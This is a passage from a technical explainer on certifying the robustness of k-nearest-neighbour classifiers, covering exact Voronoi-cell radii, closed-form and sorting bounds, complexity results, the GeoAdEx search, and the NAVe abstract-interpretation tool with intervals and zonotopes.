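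The algorithm first sorts the examples of other classes by their distance from z and starts with the nearest, which is likely to give a short attack. In the four-point example, it starts with (2, 0) and finds an attack of length 0.707. Before solving each later program, it checks the distances from z to the target's walls. If any of them exceeds the length of the shortest attack found so far, the algorithm skips the program. The result is still exact, because an attack on that target must be at least as long as the distance to each of its walls. The wall between (3, 0) and (0, 1) is 1.265 from z, so the algorithm skips the program for (3, 0).

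Screening also removes conditions from the programs that remain. Suppose there were a third A example at (−9, 0). Moving to (2, 0) is one possible attack on that target, so the shortest attack has length at most 2. After a move no longer than that, z is at most 4 from (2, 0) and at least 7 from (−9, 0). The third A example is therefore always farther from z than the target is, and the program doesn't need its condition.

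For MNIST, testing just eight same-class examples against each target screened out all but an average of 2.53 of the roughly 54,000 programs per image. Without sorting, an average of 25.49 programs remained, and the mean time per image rose from 8.3 to 36.7 seconds.

The algorithm solves the surviving programs in their dual form by greedy coordinate ascent. All weights start at zero. At each step, the algorithm uses the slope of the dual function to choose the most promising weight to adjust, then sets it to the value that maximises the function with the other weights fixed. The table shows the steps for the program for (2, 0).

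| Step | Weight for (0, 1) | Weight for (0, −1.2) | Radius proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.671 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.081 | 0.697 |
| 3 | 0.255 | 0.081 | 0.704 |
| 4 | 0.255 | 0.104 | 0.706 |
| Limit | 0.236 | 0.114 | 0.707 |

The first step reproduces the closed-form bound, and each later step raises the bound. Every row is a valid certificate for this target, so the solver can stop once the radius is large enough for the developer's purpose.

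Adjusting one weight at a time works well because most weights stay at zero. A weight is positive only if the best attack ends exactly on the corresponding wall. In 100 sampled MNIST programs with about 7,600 weights each, an average of about 50 weights were positive at the optimum. On a tenth of the MNIST data, this greedy method was more than 60 times faster than three general-purpose solvers.

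### Results on images

Wang and colleagues tested 100 images from MNIST and 100 from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. The table gives the mean l2 perturbation size and the total time for the 100 MNIST images.

| Method | Kind of result | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Seconds (MNIST) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-form bound | Lower bound | 1.370 | 1.073 | 102 |
| Full algorithm | Exact | 1.491 | 1.128 | 178 |
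| Ten nearest programs only | Attack | 1.491 | 1.128 | 108 |
| Nearest program only | Attack | 1.530 | 1.142 | 44 |
| Attack on a smoothed copy of 1-NN | Attack | 1.616 | 1.264 | 164 |
| Straight line, best of ten targets | Attack | 1.755 | 1.413 | 512 |
| Straight line, one target | Attack | 1.851 | 1.446 | 145 |

(The totals imply less than two seconds for each image, compared with the 8.3 seconds above, apparently because these runs handled images in parallel.)

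The mean closed-form bound is 92 per cent of the mean exact radius on MNIST and 95 per cent on Fashion-MNIST. Computing the exact radius took less than twice as long, so there is little reason to stop at the bound for data of this size. The bound is more useful when someone needs radii for very many inputs. Voráček and Hein compare each target only with the nearest example of z's own class, which reduces the work to one pass through the data and makes the bound fast enough to use during training. Computing their bound under the l2 norm took 33 seconds for all 10,000 MNIST test images, whereas exact radii took 0.49 seconds per image.

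Trying straight lines towards ten targets instead of one lowered the MNIST mean by only 0.096, took more than three times as long, and still gave a result 18 per cent above the exact value. Solving only the program for the nearest target came much closer to the exact value, in less than a third of the time taken by a single straight line. Most of the older attack's error evidently came from the direction in which it moved the input, not from a poor choice of target.

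Solving only the ten nearest programs gave the same mean as the full algorithm to three decimal places, but it does not certify a safe radius. The full algorithm takes longer because it also rules out a closer cell among all the remaining examples.

### Other norms and other distances

If the threat is an l1 or l∞ change, the cells remain the same and only the quantity to minimise is different. Linear programs then take the place of the quadratic ones. For l∞ the solver finds the smallest number t such that

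−t ≤ δₘ ≤ t for every feature m, and Aδ + b ≥ 0.

For l1, each feature has its own limit tₘ, with −tₘ ≤ δₘ ≤ tₘ, and the solver minimises the sum of the limits. With d features, the l∞ program has d + 1 variables and the l1 program has 2d, and each adds 2d conditions to those for the walls. Wang and colleagues used the l∞ version when they compared 1-NN with a neural network. The l∞ program can also handle tolerances that differ between features. Replacing t with t·rₘ, where rₘ is the tolerance for feature m, makes the answer the factor by which all the tolerances could grow before the label changes. A feature that cannot vary has rₘ = 0.

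Weighted sums work as certificates here too. In the four-point example, adding 1.2 times the first condition for (2, 0) to the second eliminates δ₂ and leaves 4.4δ₁ ≥ 3.08, so δ₁ is at least 0.7 and no smaller l∞ change can reach that target.

The closed-form bound also applies to changes measured in other norms. Voráček and Hein give the general rule, which is to measure xj − xi in the denominator using the dual of the norm that measures the change. For l1 changes, this is the largest absolute difference in any one feature, and for l∞ changes it is the sum of the absolute differences over all features.

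| Norm of the change | Closed-form bound for z | Exact ε* |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| l2 | 0.671 | 0.707 |
| l∞ | 0.500 | 0.700 |

Under l1, the bound proves that the straight-line attack of length 0.75 is optimal. Under l∞, the bound is much looser. For the MNIST prototypes, the check for exactness likewise settled more images under l1 (44 per cent) than under l∞ (21 per cent).

Changing the distance that selects the neighbour has more serious consequences, because the squares cancel only for Euclidean distance. With Manhattan distance, as Barceló and colleagues illustrate, the points equally far from two examples do not form a flat surface, and finding the distance to a cell is no longer a convex problem. Voráček and Hein worked out how hard it is to find ε* for all nine combinations of distance and threat, for inputs whose features lie between 0 and 1.

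| Distance that selects the neighbour | l1 change | l2 change | l∞ change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan (l1) | NP-hard | NP-hard | Polynomial |
| Euclidean (l2) | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| l∞ | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The exception in the Manhattan row arises because a single move is best for the attacker against every example of z's class at once. An attacker who can change every feature by up to r does best to move each one towards the target's value by r, or until it reaches that value, so one point is enough to test each target. Under an l1 or l2 limit, the attacker has to choose which features to change, because they all share one limit. Voráček and Hein show that this choice contains the knapsack problem, the NP-hard task of packing the most valuable items within a weight limit, even when there is only one example of each class.

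With l∞ neighbours, combining many walls is difficult, but the distance to a single wall is still easy to compute, so the min-max bound can still be used. For an l∞ classifier on MNIST and l∞ changes, it gave a mean radius of 0.362 with the pixel limits included, only slightly more than the 0.355 from the triangle inequality. A developer who expects to need exact radii, or certificates against several kinds of change, therefore has a reason to choose Euclidean distance, provided that the resulting classifier performs well enough.

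## Bounding the safe radius when several neighbours vote

An attacker changes a 1-NN label by moving the input until its nearest example belongs to another class. With 3-NN and two classes, two of the three nearest examples must belong to the other class, and there are far more ways to choose two examples than one. The quadratic programs of the 1-NN method still apply, but their number grows so quickly with k that solving them all soon becomes impractical. Developers can instead quickly compute a lower bound on ε* and run attacks to see how far below the true value it might be.

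### Cells that belong to sets of examples

The order-k Voronoi cell of a set of k examples contains every input that is closer to all k members than to any example outside the set. All inputs in a cell have the same k neighbours and therefore the same label. With k = 1, these are the ordinary Voronoi cells.

In the four-point example, each set of three omits one example, and its cell is the region where the omitted example is the farthest of the four. The set that omits (3, 0) contains both A examples, so its cell is the wedge that 3-NN labels A. The cells of the set that omits (0, 1) and the set that omits (0, −1.2) together make up the region labelled B. The set that omits (2, 0) has no cell, because (2, 0) lies inside the triangle formed by the other three examples and so is never the farthest.

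The 60,000 training images of MNIST form about 3.6 × 10^13 sets of three and 6.5 × 10^21 sets of five. Many of these sets may have no cell, but an algorithm would have to find out which. The cells also have more walls, or facets. Crossing a facet swaps one of the k neighbours for one of the n − k other examples, so a cell can have up to k(n − k) facets, which is 179,991 for 3-NN on MNIST.

The exact calculation can use votes instead of the order-k diagram. When k is odd, a majority takes m = (k + 1)/2 votes. For two classes, *Provably Robust Metric Learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) formulates the problem as a search over every choice of m examples from the other class, which will form the majority, and m − 1 examples from the input's own class, which may be at any distance. Each choice requires finding the shortest change that brings the input at least as near to each of the m examples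 as to every remaining example of its own class. The shortest of these changes has length ε*. With 6,000 examples in each class, the search involves 6,000 optimisation problems for k = 1, about 10^11 for k = 3 and about 3 × 10^30 for k = 9.

### How hard the exact problem is

A cleverer algorithm might avoid this enumeration. Barceló and colleagues prove how far that is possible for two classes and odd k, when the same distance is used to select the neighbours and measure the change to the input. The table gives their results for two questions about an input, which are whether any input within a given distance has a different label, and whether certain features are a sufficient reason for the label, meaning that fixing them guarantees it.

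| Distance | Label change within a given distance, any fixed odd k | Guarantee from fixed features, k = 1 | Guarantee from fixed features, any fixed odd k ≥ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Manhattan | NP-complete | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Hamming (binary features) | NP-complete | Polynomial | coNP-complete |

(A coNP-complete problem is one where a counterexample is easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, proving that none exists can take exponential time.)

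The polynomial running time in the Euclidean row is n^O(k). Because k appears in the exponent, an algorithm that is practical for k = 1 can be far too slow for k = 9. Barceló and colleagues also show that this is probably unavoidable for the first question, which is NP-complete if k is part of the input and W[1]-hard with k as the parameter. W[1]-hardness is strong evidence against any algorithm in which a larger k multiplies the running time by some factor but leaves the power of n unchanged.

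Their proof turns the search for a label change into a search for a clique, a group of nodes in a network that are all linked to one another. Each node becomes a positive example at distance α from the input. Linked nodes are also α apart, and unlinked nodes are slightly farther apart. The proof places m negative examples at the input itself (the full version spreads them out a little so that no two coincide). To change the label, an attacker has to move the input at least as close to m positive examples as to the negative ones. The shortest such move has length α√(m/(2(m + 1))) if the m positive examples form a clique, and is longer if any two of them are unlinked. Anyone who could quickly find the smallest label change for large k could therefore quickly find large cliques, which nobody knows how to do.

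With Manhattan distance, the first question is NP-complete even if each class has only (k + 1)/2 examples. For instance, a 3-NN classifier with four stored examples can be a hard case if it has many features. The proof starts from a hard 1-NN problem with one example of each class and adds (k − 1)/2 further examples of each class close to the input. The added examples always vote, but their votes cancel out, so the original pair determines the result.

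The last two columns show a different effect of voting. With k = 1 and Manhattan or Hamming distance, an attacker who can set some features freely does best by copying those features from the target example, so the verifier needs only one test per target. With k = 3, the attacker has to approach two examples at once, and copying from one may move the input away from the other.

It is an open question whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for Euclidean distance with k ≥ 3 and many classes. Barceló and colleagues' method extends to more classes, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of classes. Their experiments used only k = 1.

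### A bound that needs only sorting

Wang and colleagues introduced a version of the closed-form 1-NN bound for every odd k in 2019. It uses the same distances to walls. Let Cij be the distance from the input z to the wall between an example xi of z's class and an example xj of the other class, or 0 if z is already on xj's side.

If a change δ flips the label of z, then at least m of the k nearest examples belong to the other class, and at most m − 1 belong to z's own class. Each of those m examples is at least as near as every own-class example outside the k nearest, so δ has crossed all the walls between them.

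Let xj be one of the m examples. At most m − 1 own-class examples got a vote, and only their walls can remain uncrossed. Even if these are the m − 1 farthest walls, δ must reach the next farthest, so the length of δ is at least Dj, the m-th largest value of Cij over all own-class examples xi.

This is true of all m examples at once, so δ is at least as long as the largest of their m values of Dj. The attacker can choose the m examples with the smallest values, but the largest of those is still the m-th smallest overall. Hence

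ε* ≥ the m-th smallest over j of (the m-th largest over i of Cij).

With k = 1, this is the min-max formula from the previous section. For z = (0, 0) in the four-point example with k = 3, m is 2 and the distances are as follows.

| Example of class B | Wall with (0, 1) | Wall with (0, −1.2) | Second largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.671 | 0.549 | 0.549 |
| (3, 0) | 1.265 | 1.170 | 1.170 |

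The certified radius is the second smallest value in the last column, 1.170, which is also the exact value of ε*. The nearest point on the wall between (3, 0) and (0, −1.2) is (1.09, 0.43). At that point, (2, 0) and (0, 1) are the two nearest examples and the other two tie for third place, so any further step across the wall gives B a second vote.

The bound is not always exact. The input (2, 0) has 3-NN label B, with a bound of 0.687 and an exact radius of 0.707. The nearest point on the critical wall is (1.36, −0.25), but 3-NN still labels that point B because (0, 1) is the farthest example from it. The attacker must continue to the tip of the A wedge at (1.3, −0.1). The bound misses this because, as with 1-NN, it is calculated from each wall separately. For larger k it has another weakness, because it allows each of the m examples to leave a different group of own-class walls uncrossed,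 whereas a real attack has to leave the same group uncrossed for all of them.

(Going from 1-NN to 3-NN raises the exact radius of z from 0.707 to 1.170, but lowers that of (2, 0) from 1.118 to 0.707.)

A verifier only has to compute the distances for all pairs and do some sorting, so the time grows with n² and hardly depends on k. With 6,000 examples in each class, there are 36 million pairs per input. As before, the verifier can save time by leaving out own-class examples, but it must include every example of the other class.

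The bound also holds for more than two classes if the verifier treats all the other classes as one. A class with m of the k votes cannot lose, so any label change still requires m votes from the other classes. The bound can be looser, however, because those votes may be split between classes and fail to change the label. With k = 5, for example, two votes for class A beat one vote each for B, C and D. Wang and colleagues extended the bound to Mahalanobis distances in 2020.

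### Are the bounds "tight"?

Wang and colleagues (2019) call both their lower bounds and their attacks for larger k "tight". They tested both on 100 correctly classified images from Binary-MNIST, which contains only the digits 0 and 8. The last column is calculated from their reported means.

| k | Mean lower bound | Mean distance of their attack | Excess of attack over bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.268 | 2.494 | 10% |
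| 3 | 2.230 | 3.089 | 39% |
| 5 | 2.201 | 3.417 | 55% |
| 7 | 2.193 | 3.636 | 66% |
| 9 | 2.183 | 3.786 | 73% |

"Tight" is a fair description for k = 1, but not for k = 9. At k = 9, the attack beats the older attacks of moving straight towards a nearby group of examples of the other class (mean distance 4.173) and moving towards the class average (5.176), but this only shows that those attacks were worse.

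Increasing the number of voters from k = 1 to k = 9 lowers the bound by 4 per cent but raises the attack's distance by 52 per cent. The true mean lies between the two figures in each row, so 9-NN could be anywhere from about an eighth less robust than 1-NN to two-thirds more robust. A developer would pick k = 1 based on certified radius but k = 9 based on resistance to this attack. For a 9-NN image with a bound near 2.2 and an attack distance near 3.8, it is unknown whether a change of length 3 can flip the label.

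Part of the gap probably comes from the attack. It chooses m nearby examples of the other class and solves an optimisation problem that moves the input closer to each of them than to any example of its own class. It then drops m − 1 of the own-class examples that constrained the solution and solves the problem again. For k = 9, this tries only one combination of examples out of about 10^30. A better attack would narrow the gap by lowering the upper bound.

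### Searching outwards through the cells

Sitawarin and colleagues developed such an attack, GeoAdEx, which in its exact form is also a verifier. Their algorithm explores the order-k cells around an input in order of distance:

1. Find the cell that contains the input, calculate the distance from the input to each of its facets, and put the facets in a queue with the nearest first.
2. Take the nearest facet from the queue and look at the cell on its other side.
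3. If that cell has a different label, stop. The distance to the facet is ε*.
4. Otherwise, add the new cell's facets to the queue and return to step 2.

For z = (0, 0) with k = 3, the search starts in the cell that omits (3, 0). Any adjacent cell replaces one of the three current neighbours with (3, 0). Replacing (2, 0) gives the set that has no cell, so the starting cell has only two facets, at distances 1.170 and 1.265. The algorithm takes the nearer one, finds label B on the other side and stops at 1.170.

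Facets leave the queue in order of increasing distance. If the search stops early, the distance to the last facet taken from the queue is a lower bound on ε*, because every cell reachable by a shorter route has the original label. The distance to the closest label change found so far is an upper bound. A developer who needs a radius of 0.5 can therefore stop the search once it takes a facet more than 0.5 away.

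The facets are hard to find. For each cell, the exact version may have to check k(n − k) possible swaps and solve a quadratic program for each one that simpler tests cannot rule out. Sitawarin and colleagues prove that an example can enter the set only if its ordinary Voronoi cell touches that of one of the k current neighbours. This shortens the list, but working out which ordinary cells touch takes a lot of computation when there are many features. For k > 1 they therefore use an approximation that considers only the examples closest to each current neighbour. With 20 examples per neighbour and k = 3, this leaves at most 180 swaps to check for each cell, compared with up to 44,991 in the exact version for a dataset of 15,000 examples.

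The approximation can miss a facet, and therefore a nearby cell with a different label. The distance to the last facet is then no longer a valid lower bound, and a completed search may not have found ε*. Using fewer walls can also make a facet seem closer than it is or introduce one that doesn't exist. Sitawarin and colleagues correct this second error for facets that lead to a different label by checking them against the full set of walls, so every label change the algorithm reports is genuine. The approximate version is still only an attack and cannot certify a safe radius.

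They compared this version with three older attacks on seven datasets, using 100 test inputs in each of ten runs. GeoAdEx considered 20 examples per neighbour and had a limit of 100 seconds per input. In the table, fmnist06 is a two-class subset of Fashion-MNIST reduced to 25 features, and Gaussian is synthetic. The middle columns show how much smaller GeoAdEx's mean perturbation was than the best older attack's. A minus sign means it was larger.

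| Dataset | Examples | Features | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 490 | 14 | 14.1% | 3.0% | −0.5% | 34 |
| Covtype | 2,000 | 54 | 25.0% | 18.6% | 14.8% | 7 |
| Diabetes | 568 | 8 | 25.5% | 16.0% | 4.5% | 20 |
| Fourclass | 662 | 2 | 0.6% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 14 |
| Gaussian | 10,000 | 20 | 3.6% | 13.4% | 9.2% | 25 |
| Letters | 15,000 | 16 | 3.3% | 0.4% | −2.1% | 40 |
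| fmnist06 | 12,000 | 25 | 2.9% | 1.0% | −1.8% | 64 |

The average reduction was 11 per cent for k = 3, 8 per cent for k = 5 and 4 per cent for k = 7. GeoAdEx did best where the classes overlap, because small cells of the other class lie close to the input there and the older attacks tend to miss them. Its advantage shrinks as k grows, which is consistent with the search having more cells to get through in its 100 seconds.

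These results also give a rough idea of how much of the Binary-MNIST gap a better attack might close. On fmnist06, Wang and colleagues' greedy attack needed perturbations 9 per cent larger than GeoAdEx's for k = 3 and 19 per cent larger for k = 7. If the differences were the same on Binary-MNIST, GeoAdEx would lower the k = 7 figure from 3.636 to about 3.06. The bound may well be loose too, since 3.06 is still 40 per cent above it.

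GeoAdEx took between 2 and 24 times as long as the greedy attack. Sitawarin and colleagues report identical running times for k = 3, 5 and 7, so their figures do not show how running time grows with k. The speed of GeoAdEx also depends on how many examples it considers per neighbour. On Diabetes, 41 of 100 searches ran out of time with 5 examples per neighbour, 10 with 60, and 17 with 120. The search misses nearby label changes and continues outwards if it considers too few examples, and it spends too long on each cell if it considers too many. Longer runs on Australian, Covtype and Diabetes improved GeoAdEx, which then beat the next-best attack by 10 to 20 per cent, but improved the older attacks little.

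### Which method to use

A developer should first check whether a larger k improves accuracy enough to justify the extra computation. On the seven datasets, going from k = 1 to k = 3 raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on Gaussian and 6 on Diabetes, but changed it by less than 2 points on four others and lowered it by 4 on Covtype. With k = 1, the exact radius is quick to compute. The quadratic-program method of Wang and colleagues took 78 seconds on Letters, compared with 7,450 seconds for the exact version of GeoAdEx.

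If k has to be 3 or more, the developer should fix the required radius and compute the sorting bound for every input. Any input whose bound exceeds the radius is certified. On each remaining input, the developer can run a fast attack, then the approximate GeoAdEx if the fast attack fails. If either attack changes the label within the radius, the input is not robust at that radius.

The exact search is worth running only on inputs that are still undecided, and only if the dataset is small enough. It can stop once the facet it takes from the queue lies beyond the required radius. If it runs out of time, the input remains uncertified, however many attacks have failed on it. If the tolerances form a box, a verifier designed for boxes is a better choice.

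## Certifying a box of possible feature values

Separate tolerances for each feature form a box, such as the clinic's limits of 124 to 136 mmHg for blood pressure and 5.7 to 6.3 mmol/L for glucose. A box contains infinitely many inputs, so a developer cannot run the classifier on each one. With abstract interpretation, the developer runs the classifier once on a description of the whole box. Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced this technique in 1977 to prove facts about computer programs, and researchers have since applied it to neural networks, decision trees and other classifiers.

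Abstract interpretation replaces every operation on numbers with an operation on ranges of numbers. If a patient's blood pressure lies between 124 and 136 and a stored record has 140, the difference lies between 4 and 16. The next step takes that range and returns another, wide enough to contain every result the original step could produce. A classifier's last step returns a label, so the abstract version returns a set of labels. Because no step leaves out a possible result, this set contains every label the classifier can give anywhere in the box. If the set has only one label, this proves that the classification is stable. If it has more than one, the label may change somewhere in the box, or some of the ranges may be too wide.

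### Distances as intervals

Suppose a feature can take any value between l and u, and a stored example has the value s. The largest possible difference is the distance from s to the farther end of the interval. The smallest is the distance to the nearer end, or 0 if s lies inside the interval. For Manhattan distance, the verifier adds the smallest differences over all features to get the lower end of the distance interval, and the largest differences to get the upper end. For Euclidean distance, it squares the differences before adding them. It can skip the square root because taking it does not change which of two distances is smaller.

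The table shows the result for the four-point example when both features of z = (0, 0) can vary by up to 0.4.

| Stored example | Class | Smallest squared distance | Largest squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | A | 0.36 | 2.12 |
| (0, −1.2) | A | 0.64 | 2.72 |
| (2, 0) | B | 2.56 | 5.92 |
| (3, 0) | B | 6.76 | 11.72 |

The interval for (0, 1) ends at 2.12, before either B interval begins, so (0, 1) is nearer than both B examples at every point of the box. The other A example may be even nearer at some points, but it has the same label, so the 1-NN label is A throughout the box.

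Each of these intervals contains exactly the distances that occur in the box. Features vary independently in a box, so one input can have the smallest possible difference in every feature, and another can have the largest. The verifier can still fail to prove something true, because the intervals don't show which inputs produce which distances. Suppose there is a single feature, with an A example at 2, a B example at 3, and the box [−1, 1]. Every input in the box is nearer to the A example. The distance to the A example ranges from 1 to 3, and the distance to the B example ranges from 2 to 4. Based on the intervals alone, the A example could be 2.9 away while the B example is 2.1 away. No input has both distances, because the first occurs only at −0.9 and the second only at 0.9.

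Cutting the box into smaller pieces helps. With three equal pieces, the first runs from −1 to −0.33, where the A example is at most 3 away and the B example at least 3.33. The other two pieces have the same gap of 0.33, so the verifier can prove the label for all three. (Two pieces are not quite enough, because the intervals still touch.)

### From distances to votes

NAVe, short for "kNN Abstract Verifier", is a Python tool from 2023 that uses this method to certify k-NN classifiers for any k. It works in four steps:

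1. Compute the distance interval of every stored example and sort the examples by the lower ends of their intervals.
2. Give each label a minimum and a maximum number of votes, both starting at 0, and go through the first k examples. If every later example with a different label is certainly farther away, add 1 to both counts for the current example's label. Otherwise, add 1 only to the maximum. If the certain votes total less than k, continue down the list, and raise the maximum for the label of any example that might displace one of the first k.
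3. Raise the minimums where possible. There are k votes in total, so a label must receive at least k minus the sum of the other labels' maximums.
4. Return every label that might still win. A label cannot win if another label's minimum is higher than its maximum.

Suppose the first feature lies between 1 and 3, the second between 3 and 5, and the classifier uses Manhattan distance with three stored examples.

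| Stored example | Label | Distance interval |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) | Red | 0 to 4 |
| (8, 4) | Red | 5 to 8 |
| (9, 4) | Green | 6 to 9 |

With k = 3, the vote of (1, 5) is certain, but the vote of (8, 4) is not, because the green example might be nearer. Red therefore has between one and two votes after the second example. Nothing comes after the green example, so green has exactly one vote. Step 3 then raises red's minimum to 3 − 1 = 2 votes. Red is the only label left, so NAVe certifies the box.

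With k = 2, the green example (9, 4) might displace (8, 4), so red gets one or two votes and green gets none or one. NAVe returns both labels, since one vote each would be a tie. In fact, (8, 4) is nearer than (9, 4) at every point of the box, so both votes always go to red. As in the one-dimensional example, the distance intervals overlap even though the order of the distances never changes.

Counting votes separately for each label can also lose information, because separate counts do not reflect that a vote gained by one label is lost by another. Step 3 recovers some of this information. For example, if k = 7 and the only two labels can receive 2 to 4 votes and 1 to 3 votes, the votes add up to seven only if the result is 4 to 3, so the first label wins.

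NAVe treats one example as nearer than another only if its distance interval ends strictly before the other's begins. A certificate therefore holds however the classifier breaks ties in distance, as the clinic's specification requires. NAVe mainly calculates one distance interval for each stored example and then sorts the intervals. For two classes of 6,000 examples each, it needs 12,000 intervals, while the sorting bound needs 36 million pairs.

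### Why the certified box is too small

For a box of half-width r around z in the four-point example, the interval method certifies the 1-NN label as long as

r² + (1 + r)² < (2 − r)².

The left-hand side is the largest squared distance to (0, 1), and the right-hand side is the smallest squared distance to (2, 0). The inequality holds for r below √12 − 3, or 0.464. But the method is comparing distances at two different inputs, because the largest distance to (0, 1) occurs at the bottom corners of the box and the smallest distance to (2, 0) occurs halfway up its right side.

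A verifier can avoid this loss by comparing both distances at the same input. With Euclidean distance, the squares of the input's features cancel, as they did in the calculation of the walls between Voronoi cells. Example xi is nearer than xj throughout the box exactly when

(|z − xj|² − |z − xi|²) / 2 > the sum over all features m of rₘ|xjₘ − xiₘ|,

where rₘ is the half-width of the box in feature m. The left-hand side measures how far xi is ahead at the centre of the box, and the right-hand side is the most that a move within the box can take away from that lead. For (0, 1) and (2, 0), the lead is 1.5 and a move can remove up to 3r of it, so this test certifies every r below 0.5. That is also the closed-form bound for l∞ changes.

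The exact value is 0.7. At r = 0.5, the corner (0.5, −0.5) is 1.58 from both (0, 1) and (2, 0), so the pairwise test cannot certify a larger box. The label at that corner is still A, because the other A example is only 0.86 away. The pairwise test requires a single A example to be nearer than (2, 0) throughout the box, but it is enough for (0, 1) to be nearer in the upper part and (0, −1.2) in the lower part. The linear program that Wang and colleagues use for l∞ changes accounts for both A examples together and so finds 0.7.

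| Test | Certifies half-widths below | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Interval distances | 0.464 | Compares distances at different inputs, and needs one A example for the whole box |
| One pair at a time | 0.500 | Needs one A example for the whole box |
| All walls together | 0.700 | None |

The pairwise method improves little on the interval method here because of where the examples lie. For a single feature, let a and b be the distances from the centre of the box to the values of the nearer and farther example, with b at least r. If both values are on the same side of the centre, the interval method's lower bound on the lead in squared distance is 4r times the smaller of a and b below the pairwise bound. If they are on opposite sides, the two bounds are equal. In the one-dimensional example the loss is 4 × 1 × 2 = 8, which more than cancels the true lead of 3. These losses add up over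 features, so the interval method can perform badly on data with many features even when the box is narrow.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope describes a set of possible values and also records how quantities depend on one another, using noise symbols that each stand for an unknown number between −1 and 1. In the one-dimensional example, the input is x = ε, its distance to the A example is 2 − ε, and its distance to the B example is 3 − ε. Both distances contain the same ε, so it cancels when the verifier subtracts the first from the second, leaving a difference of 1. The A example is therefore always nearer, and the label is A.

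Sums and multiples of zonotopes are exact, but absolute values and squares are not, because their graphs are not straight lines. For example, to represent |0.5 + ε|, NAVe encloses the V-shaped graph between two parallel lines. The result is 0.625 + 0.5ε, with an error of up to 0.375 in either direction. It allows values as low as −0.25, although an absolute value cannot be negative. NAVe uses its own algorithm for this operation because its developers knew of no published one.

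Squares can make zonotopes less precise than intervals. Suppose the A example is at 0, the B example is at 4.1, and the input lies between 0 and 2. The squared distances range from 0 to 4 and from 4.41 to 16.81, so intervals prove that the label is A. As a zonotope, the input is 1 + ε, and its squared distances are

1 + 2ε + ε² and 9.61 − 6.2ε + ε².

The two ε² terms are equal and should cancel, but a zonotope keeps the linear part of each expression and replaces each ε² with a separate unknown between 0 and 1. At ε = 1, the verifier must then allow for a squared distance of 4 to the A example and 3.41 to the B example, so it cannot prove that the A example is nearer.

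When zonotopes compare two Euclidean distances, this effect loosens the bound by up to r² per feature, whichever side of the input the examples lie on. Zonotopes are still usually tighter than intervals when r is small. With r = 0.02 and both examples at least 0.3 from the input on the same side, intervals loosen the bound by at least 0.024 and zonotopes by at most 0.0004. For wide boxes, intervals can be tighter. In the four-point example, they certify half-widths up to 0.464, while zonotopes certify only up to 0.436.

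NAVe's developers found that zonotopes certified more inputs than intervals did, often many more. The one exception was the German dataset of credit applicants at a perturbation of 0.02 with k = 1, where intervals certified 85 per cent and zonotopes 84.5 per cent, a difference of one applicant. The pairwise formula avoids both kinds of loss for Euclidean distance, but zonotopes also work with Manhattan distance.

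### Categories and round perturbation sets

A box around a categorical feature contains impossible inputs, which can prevent a proof. Suppose there are two stored examples, a red object of size 1 in class A and a red object of size 3 in class B. The input has a size between 0 and 1, and its colour is unknown (red, green or blue). It is always nearer to the A example, because its colour adds the same amount to both distances. If each colour has its own 0-or-1 coordinate and the verifier lets all three vary between 0 and 1, the Manhattan distance ranges from 0 to 4 for the A example and from 2 to 6 for the B example. The proof fails because these intervals overlap. NAVe therefore runs once for each colour. For a red input, the intervals are 0 to 1 and 2 to 3, which don't overlap. For a green or blue input, both intervals shift up by 2, so all three runs succeed.

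A perturbation set that is not a box must be enclosed in one before this method can certify it. Every l1 or l2 ball of radius r fits inside the box of half-width r, so a certificate for the box also covers the ball. But the box can be much larger than the ball. With 100 features, its corners are 10r from the centre, and a label change near one of them would prevent certification even if the whole l2 ball is safe. For Euclidean threats, methods based on distances to walls are usually a better choice.

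### What NAVe certified on real data

NAVe's developers tested it with k = 1, 3, 5 and 7, using Manhattan and Euclidean distance, and intervals and zonotopes. They scaled every numerical feature to between 0 and 1, so a perturbation of 2 per cent lets each one move by up to 0.02 in either direction. In their main result, NAVe proved more than 90 per cent robustness on several datasets for all four values of k, for perturbations of up to 2 per cent.

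Results on other datasets were much worse. The table gives the largest perturbation up to which zonotopes certified more than 80 per cent of test inputs for every k and both distances.

| Dataset | Largest perturbation with more than 80% certified |
|---|---|
| Australian | 10% |
| BreastCancer | 5% |
| Fourclass | 3% |
| Pendigits | 3% |
| Diabetes | 0.5% |
| Letter | 0.5% |
| Satimage | 0.5% |

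On three of the seven datasets, even the 80 per cent level holds only for perturbations of up to 0.5 per cent of a feature's range, a quarter of the headline figure. If blood pressure runs from 90 to 190 mmHg, that is 0.5 mmHg, while the clinic needs to cover 6 mmHg in either direction. A developer could not assume that k-NN on medical data would meet such a specification.

The percentages in the table are also for stability, and a stable label can be wrong. On Diabetes, where k-NN was only about 70 per cent accurate, Euclidean intervals certified more than 80 per cent of inputs as stable at perturbations of up to 0.5 per cent, but only around 60 per cent as robust. On Australian, they certified every test input as stable at 0.1 per cent for every k, so the share of robust inputs equalled the accuracy.

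A low certified rate could mean that many labels change within the box, or that the verifier is too imprecise to prove that they don't. NAVe's developers suspect imprecision on Letter, whose large training set and many features make overlapping distance intervals more likely. On Diabetes, the low accuracy suggests that the classes are hard to separate. NAVe's results alone cannot show which explanation applies to either dataset.

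The fairness tests are easier to interpret. In the simplest version, only a sensitive category could change, so NAVe could check every case exactly. On Compas, a dataset of criminal defendants, the label stayed the same for every recorded race for an average of 64.7 per cent of people over the four values of k. For the rest, changing race alone could change the label. On German, changing gender left the label unchanged for 83.8 per cent. The fairest k was always 7 on Compas and usually 1 on German.

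The tests ran on a virtual machine with one processor and 1 GB of memory. The slowest case was Compas with Euclidean distance and zonotopes, which took about four minutes per person on average. Encoding the categories probably caused the delay, since it increased the number of features from 10 to 370.

### Searching every possible order of neighbours

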